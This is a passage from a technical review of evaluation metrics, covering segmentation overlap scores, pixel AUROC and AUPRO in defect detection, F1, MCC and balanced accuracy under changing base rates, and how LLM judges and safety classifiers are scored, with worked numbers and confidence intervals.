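Under these rules, liver segmentation needs both an overlap score and a boundary measure, while the group treats multiple sclerosis lesions as an object-detection problem. Under the scheme, users should also calculate a score for each image before averaging.

The group argues that training a network on the Dice loss is not a reason to test it with Dice. The purpose of the mask should determine the metric, and the metric can then guide the choice of loss.

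The group acknowledges that there is no set of known best metrics against which to check its advice. The evidence for the scheme is expert agreement, feedback from other researchers and a set of worked cases. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, a 2025 review by Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, likewise recommends several complementary metrics suited to the task. Using several metrics makes it harder to name a single winner.

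### Pixel-level AUROC in defect detection

Factories use cameras to find scratches, cracks and missing parts. Many programs learn only from images of good products, then score how unusual each pixel of a new image looks. Researchers commonly compare these programs on the MVTec dataset, which contains 5,354 photographs of items such as screws, carpets and hazelnuts.

Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet (2023), in *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry*, write that nobody should ever use accuracy to score defect segmentation. Many researchers use pixel-level AUROC, which treats each pixel as a separate case. But the survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) found that some leading methods reached a pixel-level AUROC of about 97% and still marked too much background around each defect.

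For example, an image might have a million pixels, of which 1,000 are defective. A program gives its highest scores to a blob of 30,000 pixels around the defect, in random order within the blob. On average, 14,500 normal pixels then score higher than a defect pixel. That is only 1.5% of the normal pixels, so AUROC is 0.985, but a mask of the whole blob has an IoU of 0.03.

AUROC also gives every defect pixel the same weight, so large defects dominate the score. Suppose there is one defect of 10,000 pixels and nine of 100, and a program marks only the large one. It finds 92% of the defect pixels but only one of the ten defects.

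Per-region overlap, or PRO, gives each defect the same weight. It is the share of each defect region that the program marks at a given threshold, averaged over all regions. The program that marks only the large defect has a PRO of 0.10. Plotting PRO against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve like the ROC curve. Researchers usually report the area under this curve, called AUPRO, up to a false positive rate of 30%, and divide it by 0.3 so that the maximum is 1.

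PRO has joined pixel-level AUROC more than replaced it. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports both. PRO corrects the bias towards large defects, but a 30% limit still allows 300,000 false pixels in an image with 1,000 defective ones. *EfficientAD* (2023) therefore also reports results with a limit of 5%. The blob example shows how much the limit matters:

| Score for the 30,000-pixel blob | Value |
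|---|---|
| Pixel-level AUROC | 0.985 |
| AUPRO, limit 30% | 0.95 |
| AUPRO, limit 5% | 0.71 |
| Pixel-level average precision | 0.03 |

*On Pixel-level Performance Assessment in Anomaly Detection* (2023) prefers scores based on precision and recall for this reason. Average precision exposes the blob but again favours large defects. *AUPIMO* (2024) still measures overlap with each defect but sets a far stricter limit on false positives. It scores each image separately and considers only thresholds at which the program marks between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 pixels of defect-free images.

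### Small gains in mean Dice

Papers on new segmentation networks often report an advantage of a few tenths of a Dice point, on a scale of 0 to 100. A gain this small could be due to chance, depending on the number of test images and how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from image to image. If that difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is about ±2.2 points with 20 images. Narrowing it to ±0.2 points takes about 2,400 images.

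*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. About 95% of the segmentation papers reported Dice, the most common segmentation metric. More than half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Among the segmentation papers that did, 1% gave confidence intervals. The study also estimated the probability that a claimed improvement was due to chance, using each paper's reported scores and the typical similarity between models. That probability was above 5% in 53% of the segmentation papers and 86% of the classification papers. The papers rarely published results for each image, so these figures are estimates, but they suggest that many claimed improvements are weakly supported.

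*LightMIS* (2026) proposes a very small network and carefully compares it with others. For each pair of networks, it uses the same images and resamples them 10,000 times to obtain a confidence interval for the difference in score. On a set of skin photographs, the new network scored 0.10 points below nnU-Net (interval −0.40 to 0.18) and 0.27 points below Mobile U-ViT (interval −0.55 to 0.02). Both intervals include zero, so neither network is clearly better than the new one. The paper does not conclude that they are equally good, because that would require a separate test.

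Even confidence intervals need checking. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that most researchers in the field do not know how many methods exist for calculating them or how each behaves in a given setting.

More images would narrow the intervals but would not show whether experts agree with the score. In 2021, Florian Kofler and colleagues asked trained raters to judge masks from two medical tasks, and the standard metrics agreed only moderately with their ratings. The reference outlines are also uncertain. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that replacing one annotator's outlines with another's changed the ranking in 15% of comparisons with Dice, 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with HD95, though they made only 13 comparisons. As with the retinal images, a model that gains 0.3 points may only match one annotator's habits more closely.

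## F1, MCC and balanced accuracy when the base rate changes, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who classify whole cases, such as scans, payments or chatbot answers, often report a single score at one threshold. Since 2020 they have argued about which score to trust, because F1 and MCC change with the base rate even when the detector stays the same, while balanced accuracy does not.

### One detector at four base rates

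The table follows a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Base rate | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.925 |

When positives become rarer but recall and specificity stay fixed, balanced accuracy stays the same, while F1 and MCC fall with precision. Once positives are very rare, F1 is almost proportional to the base rate, and MCC is roughly proportional to its square root.

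Balanced accuracy suits comparisons between detectors that different teams tested on different data, provided the cases are of the same kind. It gives little information about the alarms, which are nearly all false at a base rate of 0.1%. F1 and MCC measure how well the alarms match the true labels at one base rate, which is what a hospital wants to know after testing a detector on its own patients.

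### The case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, urged "all scientific communities" to prefer MCC to F1 and accuracy. MCC is high only if recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high.

In one example, 91 people are sick and 9 are healthy. A classifier correctly identifies 90 of the sick people but labels all 9 healthy people sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

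Baygin and colleagues isolate two reasons that F1 is high here. First, F1 ignores true negatives. With 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, F1 is 0.90 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000, while MCC rises from −0.10 to 0.90. Second, like Gilbert's first ratio, F1 depends on which class is called positive. With 40 true positives, 10 misses, 20 false alarms and 930 true negatives, F1 is 0.73, and swapping the two labels raises it to 0.98 but leaves MCC at 0.715.

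F1 is high in the example with 91 sick people only because the common class is the positive one. If "healthy" were the positive class, there would be no true positives and F1 would be 0. F1 is also low, at 0.17 and 0.29, in Chicco and Jurman's two examples with about 10% positives.

For a rare positive class, F1 and MCC measure nearly the same thing. As the number of true negatives grows, MCC approaches √(precision × recall), the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 is their harmonic mean. For the detector in the table, at a base rate of 1%, the geometric mean is 0.37 and MCC is 0.36. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) checked how often the two scores disagree about which of two programs better predicts faulty software. Disagreement was more common when about half the components were faulty, and less common when the two programs' F1 scores were far apart.

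F1 and MCC can still rank detectors differently when the class is rare. MCC is then close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, which penalizes a gap between them less than F1's harmonic mean does. A detector with 20% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.33 and an MCC of about 0.42, while one with 40% for both scores about 0.40 on each metric. The first detector therefore ranks higher by MCC and lower by F1.

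Chicco and Jurman also ranked five programs that detect colon cancer from the activity of 2,000 genes. A nearest-neighbour program had the highest F1 (0.87) but correctly identified only 52% of healthy people. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC (0.55) and correctly identified 69%. The ranking is weak evidence because the data came from only 62 people, 40 of them with cancer, and each of the ten test sets held about 12 people.

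### Comparing results from different data sets

A year later Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, set MCC against J and balanced accuracy. If π is the base rate and β the share of cases that the classifier flags, then

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))].

MCC is therefore J multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. For a disease that affects one person in a thousand, a test with 99% recall and 95% specificity has a J of 0.94 but an MCC of only 0.14. A positive result makes the disease 19 times as likely, but the probability is still only 1.9%. J measures how informative the test is, while MCC also depends on how far a positive result can be trusted.

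Chicco and colleagues concede that MCC is the wrong score for comparing published results. In their example, classifier A has 70% recall and 70% specificity, and classifier B has 80% for both.

| MCC | Tested at a 50% base rate | Tested at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Classifier B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If one paper tests classifier A on balanced data and another tests classifier B on data with 5% positives, A can appear better (0.4 against 0.3) even though B beats A on either data set. The recommended metric for comparing classifiers across base rates is Youden's J.

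They also find, in line with Peirce's two witnesses, that only J and balanced accuracy show how close a classifier is to guessing. MCC can be much higher than J. For example, a classifier with 90,000 true positives, 10 false positives, one true negative and no false negatives has an MCC of 0.30 and a J of 0.09.

Despite these concessions, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposed that MCC also replace AUROC as the standard metric for two-class problems. However, MCC needs a threshold, so it cannot help a developer who has not yet chosen one.

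Critics of MCC have objected mainly to its dependence on the base rate. *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) reports that MCC "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and calls it unsuitable there. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) describes MCC as reliable under imbalance but notes that its dependence on prevalence hinders comparisons across data sets. The second, narrower criticism is the better one, because a low score is accurate when only one alarm in fifty is right. It misleads only readers who treat it as a property of the detector alone.

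*ESR Essentials*, the 2025 recommendations of the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, nevertheless recommends MCC over accuracy and F1 for imbalanced classes. It also recommends checking that the prevalence in a study matches that of the target population, which matters for MCC too. None of these arguments answers the objection that all three scores fail to account for the consequences of errors.

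### When the reference labels are wrong

J and balanced accuracy are independent of the base rate only if the reference labels are correct. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and then made 10% of the reference labels wrong. The scores below are calculated from Foody's counts.

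| | Correct labels | Wrong labels, independent errors | Wrong labels, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent base rate | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

At a low base rate, when the reference wrongly labels a negative case positive, a classifier whose errors are independent of the reference's usually calls the case negative, which counts as a miss. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the reference, the case counts as a hit. These reference errors distort J as badly as MCC, and the distortion changes with the base rate.

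Foody also scored a coin-tossing classifier against reference labels that were 30% wrong, with the classifier sharing the labels' errors. At a base rate of 50%, the measured MCC was 0.60, although the true value was 0.

### Anomaly detection at base rates from 0.19% to 90%

Base rates range widely across benchmarks for anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual events. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list a time-series collection with 0.19% anomalies and a test built from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 90%. The rate can also differ between images and pixels in the same data set. In MVTec, the factory photographs, 73% of the test images show a defect but only 3.3% of their pixels are defective.

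In the first experiment, random predictions were scored 100 times at each of many base rates. The AUPRC of random predictions equals the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.90 on the CIFAR-10 test can mean no skill. Their F1 rises to about 0.70 when anomalies dominate. AUROC and MCC stay at their no-skill values on average, but a single lucky run could reach an AUROC of about 0.75, while F1 and MCC seldom varied by more than 0.05.

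Hermary and colleagues rescale MCC to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no skill. A detector that finds none of the anomalies in the time series and flags 90% of the normal points has an MCC of −0.13, which becomes 0.44 after rescaling. A reader unaware of the rescaling could mistake that for moderate skill.

They then computed each metric for every combination of recall and specificity. The four metrics behaved similarly where anomalies made up 10% to 28% of the data. Below 6% they diverged, so the choice of metric matters most for rare anomalies. F1 and AUROC differed most, and MCC and AUROC differed least. The comparison gives equal weight to every combination, including many that no useful detector would have. For a good detector, MCC and AUROC can diverge, because MCC falls as the base rate falls and AUROC does not.

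### Macro and micro averaging

With three or more classes, one can compute F1 for each class against all the others and then combine the results. Macro F1 is the plain average over classes. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes, then applies the F1 formula to the totals.

Baygin and colleagues compute F1, MCC and balanced accuracy for one classifier on 1,000 cases, with 800 in class A, 150 in B and 50 in C.

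| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| F1 of class A, B, C | 0.944, 0.733, 0.444 |
| Macro F1 | 0.707 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.888 |
| Micro F1 | 0.890 |
| Accuracy | 0.890 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean recall over classes) | 0.694 |

Micro F1 equals accuracy whenever each case has exactly one true label and one predicted label. If the classifier calls a B case "A", that one mistake is a false positive for A and a false negative for B. The false positives and the false negatives therefore each add up to the number of errors E, and the true positives add up to the number of correct cases C:

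micro F1 = 2C / (2C + E + E) = C / (C + E) = accuracy.

In the example, micro F1 and accuracy are both 1,780 / 2,000 = 0.890. Common classes dominate micro F1 just as they dominate accuracy, as Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*. The two scores can differ if cases can have several labels, or if researchers leave a class such as "none of these" out of the sums.

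Macro F1 weights classes A and C equally, which helps if the rare classes matter, but 50 cases then determine a third of the score. Macro F1 also depends on the base rate. For two classes, the macro F1 of the 90% recall detector falls from 0.92 at a base rate of 50% to 0.62 at 1%.

*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found that researchers define F1 inconsistently when there are several classes. Some calculate macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall across the classes first and compute F1 from those averages. Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 common cases correctly and the other 900 as rare, and labels all 100 rare cases correctly. Its macro F1 is 0.18 by the first method and 0.55 by the second.

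### Language models as judges

Companies that build language models want to know how often each model breaks a rule, for example by giving dangerous instructions. People cannot read every answer, so a second language model, called a judge, marks each one as a violation or not. Developers test the judge on a "golden set" of answers with trusted labels, in which violations are usually rare.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a December 2025 paper mostly by researchers at Meta, ask which score best identifies a good judge. Let x be the true share of violations among a model's answers. The judge flags a share recall × x correctly and a share FPR × (1 − x) wrongly, where FPR is its false positive rate. The observed violation rate is therefore

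y = recall × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x.

The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels when one subtracts two models' observed rates:

observed gap = J × true gap.

A judge with J = 0.5 shows half the real difference between two models. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the judge with the highest J and report it as balanced accuracy because that scale is more familiar.

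### Why the judge with the higher J can be worse

The formula gives the size of the gap but not the noise around it. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 4% and 2%, and a developer can choose between two judges.

| | High-recall judge | Low-alarm judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.595 |
| Observed rates for the two models | 8.4% and 6.7% | 2.9% and 1.7% |
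| Observed gap, in percentage points | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Standard error of the gap, 1,000 answers per model | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap | about 3,800 | about 2,500 |

The standard error of the gap is √{[y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂)] / n}, where n is the number of answers per model. Most of the high-recall judge's flags are false alarms, and their number varies from sample to sample. The low-alarm judge produces a smaller gap but much less noise, so it separates the models with a third fewer answers.

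A developer who knows a judge's error rates can undo the shrinkage by computing the true rate, x = (y − FPR) / J, from the measured rate y. For the high-recall judge, (0.084 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 4%. But the division enlarges the noise as much as the gap, so it doesn't make the gap easier to detect with a noisy judge.

For two models with similar violation rates, the gap divided by its standard error is proportional to J / √[y(1 − y)]. By the 2021 formula, this equals MCC times a factor that is the same for every judge. A judge with a higher MCC at the benchmark's own violation rate therefore needs fewer answers to separate the models. At 3%, midway between the two models' rates, MCC is 0.55 for the high-recall judge and 0.68 for the low-alarm one. If the models' true rates were 40% and 20%, the high-recall judge would separate them better.

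The same calculation weakens the two real cases in the paper. In the first, Collot and colleagues tested two safety judges on 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 |

They call judge A the right choice. By MCC, judges A and B would need almost the same number of answers to compare models that break the rules about 8% of the time, and judge B would need fewer if violations were much rarer. The second case is about whether answers follow a required format, and the base rate is 20%. One judge has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 1. Balanced accuracy narrowly favours the first, 0.61 to 0.60, but the second raises no false alarms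 and would need about a quarter fewer answers.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each ranking five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%.

| Score used to choose the judge | How often it identified the best judge |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
| F1 | 61.7% |

In further runs with golden sets containing only 0.5% to 5% violations, choosing judges by balanced accuracy still gave the smallest errors in ranking the models. However, the simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy separates good judges from useless ones very well in such a mix, but developers usually choose between judges with false positive rates of a few percent, where noise matters more. The simulation did not include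 MCC. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with 200 answers per model and a golden set of 800 in the main text, but 2,000 of each in the appendix.

All of this assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model, but Collot and colleagues warn that judges can favour answers from their own model family. If two models both break the rules 2% of the time, but the judge's false positive rate is 5% on one and 7% on the other, the observed gap is about 2 points. That is larger than the 1.7-point gap the high-recall judge produces when the models really differ by 2 points. If a similar model helped write the golden labels, shared errors also inflate every score, as in Foody's simulation.

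### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier blocks harmful requests or answers while people use a product. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, gives a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English text. These figures imply that about 16% of the test cases were harmful. At a base rate of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 11%.

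Anthropic's report on its *Constitutional Classifiers*, also from 2025, avoids the base-rate problem by measuring attacks and real traffic separately. On 10,000 artificial attempts to extract dangerous information, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, where attacks are rare, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor refused 0.05% of real traffic.

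Balanced accuracy barely changes between refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%. If both systems stopped 95.6% of attacks and almost all of their refusals were mistakes, balanced accuracy would be 0.976 for the first and 0.978 for the second. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 2% for the first and 16% for the second. Developers of classifiers for very rare events therefore do better to report recall and the false positive rate separately, along with a realistic base rate.

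### Few positives, wide intervals

A test set's size says little about how precisely it measures recall, because only the positives count. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For an observed proportion p among n independent cases, Wilson's formula gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

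| Positives found | Recall | 95% interval | Cases needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% | 1,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% | 10,000 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% | 100,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, each row would need ten times as many cases. In the set of 10,000 cases, the interval for the false positive rate is only about 0.4 percentage points either side of 5%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from recall.

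Baygin and colleagues calculate that 480 cases are enough to measure a proportion of 95% to within two points. If that proportion is a recall and the base rate is 1%, the test needs 480 positives and therefore 48,000 cases. The two Meta safety judges had 83 violations to find. Judge A found 63, for a recall interval of 66% to 84%, and judge B found 47, for an interval of 46% to 67%. The intervals overlap slightly even though the recalls differ by 19 points.

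Balanced accuracy has the same uncertainty. Its expected value does not depend on the base rate, but with 10 positives among 1,000 cases, missing one more positive lowers it by five points and lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. When a small golden set has few violations, comparisons of judges by balanced accuracy depend partly on chance, and adding clean answers does not help.

The intervals are also too narrow if cases come in groups, as neighbouring pixels do. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 700 recordings from 10 people, in which a classifier gets 85.7% right. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of 83% to 88%, while resampling whole people gives 68% to 92%. Likewise, when a judge marks several answers to each prompt, the number of distinct prompts limits how precise the estimate can be. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) studies intervals for recall,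 specificity and MCC in grouped data.
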